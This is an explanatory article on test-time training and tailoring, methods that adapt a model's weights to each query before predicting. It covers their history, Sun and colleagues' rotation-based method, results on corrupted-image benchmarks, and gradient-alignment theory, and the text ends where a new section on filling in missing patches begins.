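# Test-time training and tailoring: fitting a model to each query before it answers

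## How fitting a model to each query differs from ordinary training

Test-time training is a family of machine-learning methods that adjust a trained model to a particular input before using it to make a prediction for that input. Ordinarily, developers train a model, freeze it, and run the same frozen model on every input. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "train-then-infer" in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. Tailoring, a close relative of test-time training, adjusts the model separately for every input so that each prediction satisfies some property the designer has chosen, such as a law of physics. Many early examples came from image processing, and researchers now apply the same idea to language models, robots and medical data.

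The *query* is the input for which someone wants a prediction. Its correct answer is unknown, so something else has to guide the model's adjustment, and most of the difficulties in the subject come from this.

### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its *weights*. Write θ for all the weights together, x for an input, and f_θ(x) for the output that the network computes from x with those weights. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is. The loss that the user cares about, the *main-task loss* L_main, compares the output with the true answer, or *label*, y. To lower a loss, one takes a *gradient step*:

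θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. Training repeats this step many times over a collection of labelled examples.

Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss over all the inputs a model might receive. That loss depends on an unknown probability distribution, so in practice training minimises the average loss over the n available examples. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), calls this empirical risk minimisation, and much of his theory concerns when it is a good substitute for minimising the expected loss. A flexible network trained on few examples can bring the average loss close to zero by fitting chance features of the sample, and then do badly on new data. This is called *overfitting*, and the difference between the loss on training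 data and on new data is the *generalisation gap*.

Overfitting can happen even when new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. *Distribution shift*, by contrast, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can be hard to see. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, which researchers built later by following the original collection process as closely as they could. People label both sets equally well, but in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network misclassified 8.9% of the old test images and 17.4% of the new ones.

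*Self-supervision* gets a training signal from the inputs alone. For example, a network can be trained to predict whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with the applied rotation as the label. A loss of this kind needs no human labelling, so it can be computed on a query just as it can on a training example.

### Four routes from data to a prediction

Learning theorists studied how to use a known query long before anyone trained a deep network on one. Their approaches and tailoring can be written in the same notation, where the subscript in θ_x marks weights that depend on the query.

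| Setting | Before a query arrives | Once the query x is known | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive learning | fit θ to all the labelled data | nothing | f_θ(x) |
| Local learning | store the labelled data | fit θ_x to the labelled examples near x | f_θx(x) |
| Transductive learning | store the labelled data | process the labelled data and all the queries together | one answer per query, with no general rule in between |
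| Tailoring | fit θ to all the labelled data | turn θ into θ_x by a few gradient steps on a loss that needs no label | f_θx(x) |

Inductive learning is ordinary training. It distils the data into one set of weights and uses the resulting function everywhere. Vapnik doubted that this was always wise: the available functions might include none that predicts well over the whole input space, and still include some that predict well in one region of it. He therefore proposed to minimise a local risk, in which examples count according to their distance from the query:

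θ_x = the θ that minimises Σ K(x_i − x, b) L_main(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The kernel K might be 1 for examples within distance b of the query and 0 for the rest. If the only functions allowed are constants and the labels are yes or no, this reduces to k nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the closest examples. Vapnik wanted richer functions than constants, and a width b suited to each region. A wider neighbourhood holds more examples and gives a steadier estimate, but the same small model then has to fit a larger region.

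Bottou and Vapnik (1992) tested local estimation on handwritten and printed digits from US mail. A five-layer network with ordinary training got 5.1% of the test digits wrong, and local estimation reduced this to 3.3%, compared with roughly 2.5% for people. Locality accounts for only part of this gain, since two better-regularised versions of the global network had already reached 4.1% and 3.95%. The paper concluded that neither nearest neighbours nor a single global classifier strikes the best compromise between locality and capacity (roughly, how rich a set of functions the model can represent). In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, his note on the work, Bottou recalls that "the algorithm was quite slow". Three months later, his colleague Patrice Simard beat the record with a different technique, which had an error rate of 2.5%.

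Transductive learning estimates answers only for the given queries, without first learning a general rule. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (1999), trace the idea to Vapnik's work of 1977. They argue that estimating a function means estimating its value at every point of its domain, which is unnecessary if only a few points matter. Their algorithm treats the unknown answers as variables. It looks for the values that minimize the leave-one-out error (the error on each point after fitting to all the others) across both the labelled data and the queries paired with those values, while staying near the answers that ordinary regression would give.

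This method beat ordinary ridge regression, a standard form of linear fitting, at predicting Boston house prices, and its error fell as the number of queries grew. On a simulated robot arm, with only 64 labelled examples, it beat ridge regression when the set of queries was large. The benefit therefore came at least partly from seeing many queries at once, so these results are weak evidence of what can be learned from a single query.

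In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik consider the case of a single query. They describe transduction as inference "from particular to particular". Their procedure gives the query each of two possible labels in turn, fits a support vector machine (a classifier whose boundary depends on a few critical examples) both times, and picks the label it can assign with greater confidence. In a test on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, it made five mistakes in 100 and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one mistake. They explain that the most confident choice can differ from the most accurate one. The result is early evidence that a method that takes account of the query can still do worse than one that ignores it.

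In *Tailoring* (2021), Alet, Bauza and colleagues point out that one could run an entire transductive procedure inside the prediction function for each query, but that this would be far too slow and would repeat nearly the same computation every time. Like induction, tailoring does the shared work once, through ordinary training, which produces the *starting weights*. For each query, a short *inner loop* of gradient steps turns these into *adapted weights*, which are used only for that prediction. Local learning also has weights that depend on the query, but it builds a new small model from a handful of labelled neighbours and doesn't use a model trained on all the data.

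### Checking a prediction without its answer

The inner loop needs something to minimise. An *auxiliary loss* L_aux is a second loss, computed from the input and the model's own outputs without a label. Such losses were in wide use before tailoring, as a way of building prior knowledge into a network. The usual recipe adds the two losses together during training:

minimise Σ [ L_main(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + L_aux(θ, x_i) ]

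Alet and colleagues object to adding an auxiliary loss to the training objective for two reasons. First, training lowers the auxiliary loss only on the training examples, so the property it encodes has its own generalisation gap. A network can respect a law on every training example and break it on the query. Second, the sum of the two losses differs from the objective anyone wants. The weights that minimise it may give somewhat worse predictions in exchange for a lower auxiliary loss, and only the predictions matter to the user.

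Their example is a network that takes the positions and velocities of several planets and predicts what they will be a moment later. Under the laws of physics, total energy and total momentum must stay the same. An auxiliary loss during training can encourage the network to conserve them, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will do so for a new configuration of planets. The energy before the step can be computed from the input and the energy after it from the prediction, so the two can be compared for every query without knowing where the planets actually went.

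A smaller example uses invented numbers. A body of mass 1 drifts through empty space at velocity v = 2, so a moment later its velocity is still 2. A model with a single weight predicts the later velocity as θv, and training has left θ at 1.1, so it predicts 2.2. Kinetic energy, ½mv², should stay constant, but the prediction raises it from 2 to 2.42. Computing this discrepancy of 0.42 doesn't require knowing the true later velocity. Let L_aux be the square of the discrepancy. Its slope at θ = 1.1 is about 3.7, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.02 moves θ to about 1.026 and improves the prediction from 2.2 to about 2.05.

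This can go wrong in the same example, because a weight of −1 also conserves energy perfectly but sends the body backwards. If training had left θ at −0.9, the gradient step would have moved it towards −1 and made a bad prediction worse. Checking momentum as well would catch this mistake, but no conservation law catches every mistake. In the 2020 workshop version of *Tailoring*, Alet, Kawaguchi and colleagues note that a network that returns its input unchanged conserves energy and momentum exactly, but is wrong because the planets have moved. The auxiliary loss rules out some bad answers, and which of the remaining answers the model gives depends on its starting weights and on the inner loop being short.

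Minimising the auxiliary loss on the query itself removes that loss's generalisation gap, because the loss no longer has to generalise from training examples to the query. The main-task loss still has its own gap. Plain tailoring also leaves the mismatch of objectives unresolved, because weights that suit one objective are then adjusted for another without having been prepared for the adjustment. Alet and colleagues address this with meta-tailoring, which trains the starting weights so that predictions are good after the inner loop has run.

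### Could a bigger frozen model do the same?

Sun and colleagues, whose work first circulated in 2019 and gave test-time training its name, say the method gives a classifier a "variable decision boundary". A decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. In a frozen model, the weights θ are fixed, so the boundary is the same for every query. If the weights are instead a function θ(x) of the query x, each query in effect has its own boundary.

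They call a mapping from inputs to answers a fixed boundary, relative to a given network architecture, if a single θ gives the right output for every x. They call it a variable boundary if for every x there is some θ, possibly a different one each time, that gives the right output. For example, the straight-line model f_θ(x) = a + bx cannot trace a parabola with any single pair of weights a and b. But if a and b can change with x, so that the line is tangent to the parabola at each point, the model reproduces the whole curve.

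Sun and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves. A large enough model can represent any mapping, including the one that results from adapting a smaller model to each query. A decision boundary that changes with each query in the small model is then a fixed boundary in the large one. Gammerman and Vovk had made much the same observation about transduction in *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (2006): a method that predicts the label of any single object it receives already defines a rule, at least implicitly, and one could in principle extract and store that rule.

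Sun and colleagues concede the point about representation but make two other arguments. First, a model class big enough to contain every mapping is useless for learning, because without prior knowledge no finite amount of data can identify the right mapping. Second, choosing θ(x) for each query amounts to training at every point of the input space, but doing the computation only for the points that come up.

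This answer is reasonable, and they present it as informal, but their definition is very easy to satisfy. In the parabola example, a flat line at the correct height would satisfy it as well as the tangent does, and most classifiers can output any class for a given x if the weights can be set freely. So the existence of a good θ for each query shows little. The argument depends on the rule for finding that θ, which has to work without seeing y. Experiments have to settle whether a small adapted model beats a larger frozen one given the same data and a similar amount of computation.

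### A network trained on one photograph

The most direct predecessor of the 2019 work came from super-resolution, the image-processing task of producing a larger, sharper image from a small one. The leading networks of 2017 trained on large collections of good photographs paired with copies shrunk by a standard method, and learned to reconstruct each photograph from its copy. They did very well on test images shrunk the same way, but often did poorly on real pictures, such as old photographs, compressed downloads or shaky phone shots, which have lost detail in other ways.

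Shocher, Cohen and Irani (2017), in *"Zero-Shot" Super-Resolution using Deep Internal Learning*, trained a network without a collection of other images. Their method shrinks the query image, trains a small network to recover the query from the shrunken copy, and then applies that network to the query to enlarge it. One image provides few training examples, so the method shrinks it by many different amounts and adds rotated and mirrored versions of each pair. The network has eight hidden layers and no prior training.

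This can work because small patterns recur within a picture at different sizes. In one example, the handrails of distant balconies are too small to make out, but a nearer balcony in the same photograph shows what such a handrail looks like, and no outside database contains that evidence.

In tests by Shocher and colleagues, fitting a network to each image worked better than using a frozen pre-trained network only when the image was degraded in ways the pre-trained network's training had not covered. They measured quality in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. On a standard benchmark of images shrunk in the expected way and then doubled in size, their method scored 37.37, against 38.20 for EDSR+, the strongest pre-trained network at the time. When they blurred and shrank each photograph in its own random way, their method scored 28.81 against 27.78 for EDSR+, and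 29.68 when it was given the exact blur. With random noise or compression damage, their method scored 28.61, while EDSR+ scored 27.56, below the 27.92 of simple interpolation.

Each image took 54 seconds on a graphics processor of the period, or about five minutes in the slower setting that produced most of the reported results. Later work tried to reduce this time and avoid training from scratch. *Super-Resolution via Image-Adapted Denoising CNNs* (2018) starts with networks already trained to remove noise and fine-tunes them on the query image. Soh, Cho and Cho (2020), in *Meta-Transfer Learning for Zero-Shot Super-Resolution*, learned starting weights that give good results after a single gradient update, whereas the original method needed thousands.

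Sun and colleagues name Shocher's method as a key inspiration. They also cite a 2011 face detector by Jain and Learned-Miller, which used the easy faces in a picture to help find the harder ones. They say their method shares a philosophy with transduction but little else. In super-resolution, the query itself supplies small examples of the main task with their answers. An image to be classified comes with no labelled examples, so Sun and colleagues had to find a substitute task, and they chose predicting an image's rotation.

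### Shifted data, or a property for every query

Test-time training and tailoring can look identical in code. Both take a query, run a few gradient steps on a loss that needs no labels, and predict with the adapted weights. But they were developed to solve different problems, which affects how one should use them.

Sun and colleagues wanted to cope with distribution shift. They treat the query as a hint about the distribution it came from, so if a photograph is foggy, the model should adjust to fog. The next photograph from the same camera is probably foggy too, so it makes sense to keep the adapted weights for the next query. Each additional query also provides more evidence about the new conditions.

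Tailoring aims to make each prediction satisfy a chosen property, even when the query comes from the same source as the training data. Adapting the weights to many queries jointly does harm, because one set of weights then has to satisfy the property for all of them. In the planetary experiment of Alet and colleagues, weights adapted jointly to 6,400 queries did worse than weights adapted to each query alone. Training examples can also be treated as queries, so Alet and colleagues run the per-query adaptation (the inner loop) during training as well, a method they call meta-tailoring.

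Usage has since loosened. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues use "test-time learning" for any method that changes a model's state during use based on test-time signals, and "test-time adaptation" for the special case that handles shifted data. They distinguish both from "test-time scaling", which uses extra computation on a query, such as by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer, and typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

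## The basic procedure, worked through on images

Sun and colleagues developed test-time training on object recognition, the task of naming what a photograph shows. Their auxiliary loss measures how well the network guesses whether the photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

### One network, two branches

Learning to predict rotations can improve object recognition only if the two tasks share part of the network, so Sun and colleagues used a Y-shaped one. Every image first passes through shared layers with weights θ_e, which turn its pixels into *features*, numbers that represent things like edges, textures and shapes. The network then splits into an object branch with weights θ_m, which turns the features into a score for each class of object, and a rotation branch with weights θ_s, which turns them into a score for each of the four angles. The branches have the same design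 except for the last layer.

For CIFAR-10, the network was a 26-layer ResNet, a standard kind of image classifier whose layers come in groups, and it forked after the second of three groups. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the network had 18 layers and forked after the third of four groups. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had trained a network on both tasks in 2019 with the fork just before the final layer, and Sun and colleagues gained between half a point and a point by placing the fork earlier.

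Training minimises the sum of the two losses over the labelled images, with the weights now divided among the three parts:

minimise over θ_e, θ_m, θ_s: (1/n) Σ [ L_main(x_i, y_i; θ_e, θ_m) + L_aux(x_i; θ_e, θ_s) ]

This is *joint training*. The label y_i appears only in the first term. Each branch learns only from its own loss, but the shared layers learn from both, so they learn features that serve both tasks. This produces the starting weights. For their main baseline, Sun and colleagues stopped here and used the object branch as a frozen model.

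### From query to answer

Once a query x arrives, the inner loop lowers the second term by changing the shared layers alone:

minimise over θ_e: L_aux(x; θ_e, θ_s)

Suppose the query is a photograph of a dog, speckled with a kind of noise that no training photograph had. The program makes a batch of copies, crops each at random, mirrors some, and rotates each by one of the four angles. The copies go through the shared layers and the rotation branch. The loss on a copy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rotation branch gives to the true angle. The loss is 1.39 if the branch gives all four angles equal probability, and 0.22 if it gives the true angle a probability of 80%. The program computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ_e and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.001. It repeats this with a fresh batch from the same photograph until it has taken ten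 steps.

Finally, the unrotated photograph passes through the adapted shared layers and the object branch, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The program then discards the adapted weights and begins the next query from the starting weights.

These settings are cautious. Sun and colleagues used the learning rate from the end of training and switched off both momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. They also replaced the network's usual normalisation layers, which work badly when a batch contains only copies of one image.

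The object branch stays fixed, but its input changes. The noise has shifted the dog's features away from those the branch was trained on. If the shared layers can again produce features that show which way up the noisy picture is, those features may also help the branch identify the dog. This works only when lowering the rotation loss tends to lower the object-classification loss, a condition that Sun and colleagues turned into a theorem about the gradients of the two losses. They also tried adapting the rotation branch along with the shared layers and saw a negligible difference. With a single step there can be no difference, because the shared layers receive the same gradient either way and the rotation branch isn't used to name the object.

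### Keeping the weights for the next image

The online version suits a stream of images from the same source. Each query starts from the weights left by the previous one and takes one gradient step instead of ten. By the ten-thousandth image, the shared layers have taken ten thousand steps, each on a different image, compared with at most ten steps on a single image in the standard version. So when the online version does better, it may be because it has more evidence about the new conditions, because it has trained more in total, or both.

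Sun and colleagues shuffled each test set beforehand, so that no accident of ordering could affect the result.

### Tests on corrupted photographs

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built in 2019 by using a program to corrupt the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. There are 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Models are supposed to train only on clean images, so that the corruptions are new to them at test time.

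At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the 15 corruptions, the plain network misclassified 34.6% of the images and the jointly trained one 33.3%. Standard test-time training reduced the error to 31.0%, with some improvement on every corruption, and the online version reduced it to 20.4%. The size of the improvement varied widely by corruption. On pixelated images, the error was 51.6% with joint training, 47.2% with the standard version and 18.1% with the online version. On brightened images, which the network already handled well, the corresponding errors were 12.6%, 12.2% and 11.2%.

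Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to respond alike to an image and to a copy altered to fool it, then leaves the network frozen. This beat standard test-time training on eight of the fifteen corruptions, sometimes by a wide margin. On Gaussian noise, its error was 22.7%, against 45.6% for test-time training. But it got 73.6% of the low-contrast images wrong, and its 16.5% error on undamaged images was about twice that of the other networks. Test-time training slightly reduced error on undamaged CIFAR-10 images. Joint training cut the plain network's error from 8.9% to 8.1%, and adaptation took off another 0.2 points, a small gain that recurred over several independent trials.

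ImageNet-C is much harder. At the highest severity, the plain network classified 13.4% of the images correctly. Joint training raised this to 14.4%, standard test-time training to 16.4% and the online version to 33.7%. The online version's accuracy had risen a lot after the first 10,000 images of a corrupted stream and was still rising at the end of all 50,000. A few hundred foggy photographs are therefore unlikely to produce gains this large. A long stream doesn't always help either. On glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, the plain network and the online version both scored 6.6%.

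### Video frames and a second CIFAR-10 test set

Image damage generated by a program is a convenient but artificial kind of distribution shift. Sun and colleagues also tested their ImageNet model, unmodified, on VID-Robust, a set of 1,109 short video clips in 30 classes on which models trained on still photographs do poorly. They classified one frame from each clip. The plain network got 62.7% right, joint training 63.5%, standard test-time training 63.8% and the online version 64.3%. The standard version's gain over joint training was slight, since 0.3 points is only three or four frames out of 1,109. This was also a weak test of the online version, because the stream was shuffled and successive frames came from different clips.

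They also took the seven classes that VID-Robust shares with CIFAR-10, shrank the frames and ran the CIFAR-10 model on them. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 42.4% with joint training, 45.2% with standard test-time training and 45.4% with its online version. It improved markedly on dogs and ships but not at all on airplanes, because the rotation task doesn't work for them.

CIFAR-10.1, the second test set that people find no harder than the first, has an unintended shift that nobody can describe. Joint training reduced the plain network's error from 17.4% to 16.7%, and standard test-time training reduced it further to 15.9%, making test-time training the first method to improve an existing model on this set. On the set's 2,000 images, adaptation corrected about 16 more predictions than it made wrong. As Sun and colleagues note, this is small relative to the drop in performance between the two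 test sets. Joint training improved both sets by nearly the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at about 8.5 points, and adaptation narrowed it to 8.

### Separating joint training from adaptation

The adapted model's gain over the plain network overstates the effect of adaptation, because it includes the gain from joint training. On CIFAR-10.1 the total gain is 1.5 points, of which 0.7 come from joint training and 0.8 from adaptation. Joint training happens before any query arrives, and the resulting model could be used frozen. The table splits the results of Sun and colleagues in this way. All figures are percentage points of accuracy gained, and those for corrupted images are averages over the 15 corruptions.

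| Test images | Joint training over the plain network | Adapting to one image, over joint training | Carrying weights over, over adapting to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undamaged | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | no result |
| CIFAR-10-C, lowest severity | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10.6 |
| ImageNet, undamaged | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 1.0 | 1.9 | 17.4 |
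| Video frames, 30 classes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Video frames, seven CIFAR-10 classes | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Joint training helps more than adapting to a single image when the distribution shift is mild or absent. Under severe corruption, adapting to the image helps more, although both gains remain modest. The large gains all come from keeping the updated weights from one image to the next over a long stream of images with the same corruption. On uncorrupted images, this makes the model very slightly worse.

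The joint-training baseline was a fair comparison. Its error averaged 22.8% over all corruptions and severities of CIFAR-10-C, while the earlier system of Hendrycks and colleagues averaged 28.6% with a network four times as large.

### Why learning from the stream beat seeing it in advance

A year earlier, Sun and others had published a method for an easier setting, *unsupervised domain adaptation*, in which the developer has unlabelled images from the new source while still training the model. The method trains the shared layers to predict rotations on the old and new images together, so that their features might work on both, and uses the labelled old images to train the model to name objects. Sun and colleagues gave this method the entire corrupted test set in advance, without labels. The online version could learn only from the current image and those before it, and its score included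 the early images, on which it had barely begun to adapt.

Even so, the online version had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, and on the undamaged images. On glass blur, for example, its error was 34.4%, against 43.7%. Its error was higher on impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values (30.6% against 20.8%), and on low contrast (15.6% against 11.6%).

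Their explanation is that the older method has to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas the online version only has to suit the images now arriving. It can forget features that work for clean photographs but not for, say, frosted ones. Forgetting them doesn't hurt its performance in this test, because the clean photographs never come back. The explanation fits the results, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it separately, for instance by letting the older method drop the clean images towards the end of its training. The online version's two defeats also suggest that advance access to the corrupted images sometimes helps more than being free to forget the clean ones.

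The design of the test also favours carrying weights over. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* that every image in such a stream has the same synthetic corruption, so each additional image helps the model learn to ignore it. Real streams change over time, and as an initial test of this, Sun and colleagues steadily increased the noise on CIFAR-10 images from the lowest severity to the highest over the test set. All the methods made more errors as the noise grew, but the online version's error rose more slowly than that of joint training. The online version also beat the method with advance access on two of the three types of noise.

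### How far the benchmarks have moved

Within two years, a simpler technique beat the original result on CIFAR-10.1. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, trained their own 26-layer ResNet, which had an error of 18.4%. Averaging its predictions over altered copies of each query, without changing the weights, cut the error to 14.8%, compared with 15.9% for test-time training. Their method, MEMO, also takes one gradient step to make the averaged prediction more confident, and reached 14.7%. Averaging alone therefore gave nearly all of the benefit on this set. The gradient step helped slightly more on CIFAR-10-C, where the error was 19.9% with averaging, 19.6% with MEMO and 21.5% with test-time training.

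Adapting to a single image improved accuracy much more once researchers replaced the rotation task. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) hide three quarters of the query's patches, train the network for 20 steps to fill them in, make a prediction, and then discard the updated weights. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, this raised average accuracy from 32.1% to 43.3%, a gain of 11 points, compared with two from rotation. Their network was also far larger than the one Sun and colleagues had used with rotation. Even without adaptation, it beat standard test-time training with rotation on every corruption except low contrast, and its average accuracy nearly matched the 33.7% that the small network reached after adapting to a whole stream of images.

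Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025), in *CTA*, revise the Y-shaped network because, they argue, its two losses can pull the shared layers in conflicting directions. They train one network with labels and a second without them, align the second network's features with the first's, and then adapt only the second. On CIFAR-10-C, this preparation reduced the error before adaptation from 34.0% to 28.3%, and adaptation reduced it to 12.6%. However, they adapt to batches of 128 images, so these results don't show how well the method works on single queries.

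*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent counterpart to the online version. The model receives one image at a time and carries its updated weights from one image to the next through all 15 corruptions in sequence, with no signal when the corruption changes. The method blanks out parts of each image, trains the network to give consistent and confident answers despite the missing parts, and restores the starting weights when predictions become unstable. The table gives error rates at the highest severity. For Sun and colleagues, the frozen model is the plain network.

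| Work | Benchmark | Frozen model | After adaptation | How images arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, standard | CIFAR-10-C | 34.6% | 31.0% | singly, weights reset |
| Sun and colleagues, online | CIFAR-10-C | 34.6% | 20.4% | singly, one corruption per stream |
| Barbeau and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 34.0% | 12.6% | in batches of 128 |
| Doloriel and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 28.2% | 10.8% | singly, all corruptions in turn |
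| Sun and colleagues, standard | ImageNet-C | 86.6% | 83.6% | singly, weights reset |
| Sun and colleagues, online | ImageNet-C | 86.6% | 66.3% | singly, one corruption per stream |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ImageNet-C | 67.9% | 56.7% | singly, weights reset |
| Doloriel and colleagues | ImageNet-C | 55.8% | 37.1% | singly, all corruptions in turn |

On ImageNet-C, much of the progress since 2020 has come from better frozen models. Sun and colleagues' online version removed about 20 points of error. Doloriel and colleagues' online version removed about 19, starting from a far lower error rate and on a harder kind of stream. Doloriel and colleagues also tuned their method's settings on ImageNet-C itself and then reused them on CIFAR-10-C, so the CIFAR-10-C figure is the cleaner test. With images in batches, *DOME* (2026) reports an ImageNet-C error of 33.3%, only slightly below the 33.6%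 and 33.7% it reports for two methods from 2024.

All these numbers come from tests on the same 15 kinds of damage. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual test leaves out several features of real shifts, which are open-ended and often come several at once. The mix of classes may also change along with the look of the images, and damage is seldom at its worst all the time. They add that the corruptions nearly always appear in the same order, which methods can come to exploit without anyone intending it.

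## Choosing the auxiliary loss

An inner loop lowers whatever auxiliary loss the designer picks, whether or not this improves the prediction. Sun and colleagues found that training a model to predict image rotations helped it recognize objects in damaged photographs, but it helped far more with some kinds of damage than with others, and it didn't help with airplanes. Anyone applying test-time training to a new problem needs a way to judge a candidate loss beforehand.

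### When lowering one loss lowers another

Write g_main and g_aux for the gradients of the two losses on the same query, with respect to the weights that the inner loop changes. One step moves those weights by −η g_aux. If the step is small, the main-task loss changes by about

L_main(θ − η g_aux) − L_main(θ) ≈ −η ⟨g_main, g_aux⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the two downhill directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and a small enough step on the auxiliary loss also lowers the main-task loss. This condition, called *gradient alignment*, is fairly weak, since the two directions needn't be close. But g_main depends on the true label, so nobody can check the alignment on a real query.

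Sun and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a step size that is small enough. They assume that the main-task loss is convex in the weights, meaning that between any two settings of the weights, the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values there. They also assume that the loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move, and that neither gradient is ever longer than some number G. If the inner product of the two gradients is greater than some ε > 0, one step with learning rate η = ε/(βG²) always lowers the main-task loss.

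The proof starts from smoothness, which limits how far the loss can stray from its slope:

L_main(θ − η g_aux) ≤ L_main(θ) − η⟨g_main, g_aux⟩ + ½ η² β ‖g_aux‖²

The middle term is the first-order decrease in the loss, and the last term allows for overshooting. The right-hand side is smallest at η* = ⟨g_main, g_aux⟩ / (β‖g_aux‖²), where the loss has fallen by at least ε²/(2βG²). Computing η* requires the label, but the assumptions guarantee that η* is at least ε/(βG²), so the fixed step never exceeds it. The new weights therefore lie on the line segment between the starting weights and the weights that a step of η* would give. Since the loss is lower at the η* end, by convexity it is also lower at the new weights than at the start.

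The theorem's conclusion doesn't need convexity, which deep networks lack, because substituting η = ε/(βG²) directly into the inequality gives a reduction of more than ε²/(2βG²). Other limits matter more in practice. The theorem covers only a single step, after which both gradients have changed. It guarantees a lower loss, but perhaps not one low enough to change the predicted class. Finding ε also requires labelled data.

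### The same step, helpful and harmful

Sun and colleagues illustrate the condition with a linear network in which a main head and an auxiliary head read the same features. The network can be reduced to a single shared weight, a = 0.4. If the input, main head and true label are all 1, the prediction is 0.4. With half the squared error as the loss, the main-task loss is 0.18 and its slope with respect to a is −0.6.

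Suppose the auxiliary head and the auxiliary label are both 0.5. The auxiliary prediction is 0.2, which is 0.3 too low, so the auxiliary loss is 0.045 and its slope is −0.15. A step of size 1 raises a to 0.55, and the main-task loss falls to 0.101.

If the auxiliary head is instead −0.5 and its label is 0.1, the auxiliary prediction is −0.2. This is again 0.3 too low, so the loss is still 0.045, but the slope is +0.15. The same step lowers a to 0.25 and raises the main-task loss to 0.281.

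The auxiliary loss falls from 0.045 to 0.025 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The cases differ in which weight solves the auxiliary task. With head 0.5 and label 0.5, it is a = 1, which also solves the main task. With head −0.5 and label 0.1, it is a = −0.2, and running the inner loop until it reaches that weight would raise the main-task loss to 0.72. With head −0.5 and label −0.5, the step goes to 0.55 again, so the negative head alone doesn't cause the problem.

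The inner product is 0.09 in the helpful case, so the first-order formula predicts that the main-task loss will fall by 0.09. It actually falls by 0.079, and the difference is the overshoot term, ½ × 0.15². A step of size η*, which is 4 here, would bring the loss to exactly zero.

In the full version, the input x and the two heads v and w are vectors, and the inner product works out as

(error of the main task) × (error of the auxiliary task) × (v·w) × ‖x‖²

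If the heads use entirely different features, v·w is zero and the step does not change the main prediction. So besides sharing layers, the two tasks have to use the same features within them.

### How closely alignment tracked the gains

To test whether this holds in a real network, Sun and colleagues used 75 test sets, covering 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at five severities each. For each set, they compared the average inner product on the shared layers with the improvement in test error from adaptation. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

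These correlations are high, but they are computed from averages over whole test sets and may not hold for individual images. The inner product also grows with the length of the gradients. Heavily damaged images tend to produce large losses and long gradients, and they leave the most room for improvement. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how damaged the images are rather than how closely the gradients align.

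Gandelsman and colleagues, including Sun himself, later called the theorem an "intuitive but shallow explanation" because it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, an auxiliary task that happens to have the right gradients. The criticism is fair, since alignment can be used to test candidate tasks but not to find them. The survey by Niu and colleagues sorts the signals in use into confidence, consistency between altered copies of the input, reconstruction and other self-supervision, the model's own guesses used as labels, and feedback from tools, environments or users. Known constraints on the answer, such as physical laws, also belong on this list.

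### Rotation, and tasks that are too easy or too hard

Predicting rotation rests on the assumptions that an image has a right way up and that finding it requires recognising what the image shows. Neither assumption held for the airplane frames from video. Sun and colleagues found that most of the frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation without any need to look at the airplane. And even people often can't tell which way up a picture of an airplane in open sky should be.

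If a cue gives away the answer to the auxiliary task, the loss is near zero, so the gradient is tiny and the inner loop barely changes the weights. If the task is impossible, the loss and gradient are large, but training on it can only make the network memorise an arbitrary answer. Gandelsman and colleagues found both problems with rotation prediction on ImageNet. The horizon reveals the rotation of many outdoor scenes, while a frog or lizard photographed from above looks equally plausible at any angle.

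They also had a simple way to find classes for which rotation is a poor auxiliary task. They ran an ordinary classifier on the ImageNet validation images and on copies turned by 90 degrees, dropped the classes it recognised poorly in the original images, and picked five whose accuracy changed least. On these classes, adaptation by rotation made recognition of corrupted images worse, though with only 50 images per class the counts are small. A check like this needs no adaptation, so it is worth running first.

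### Filling in missing patches

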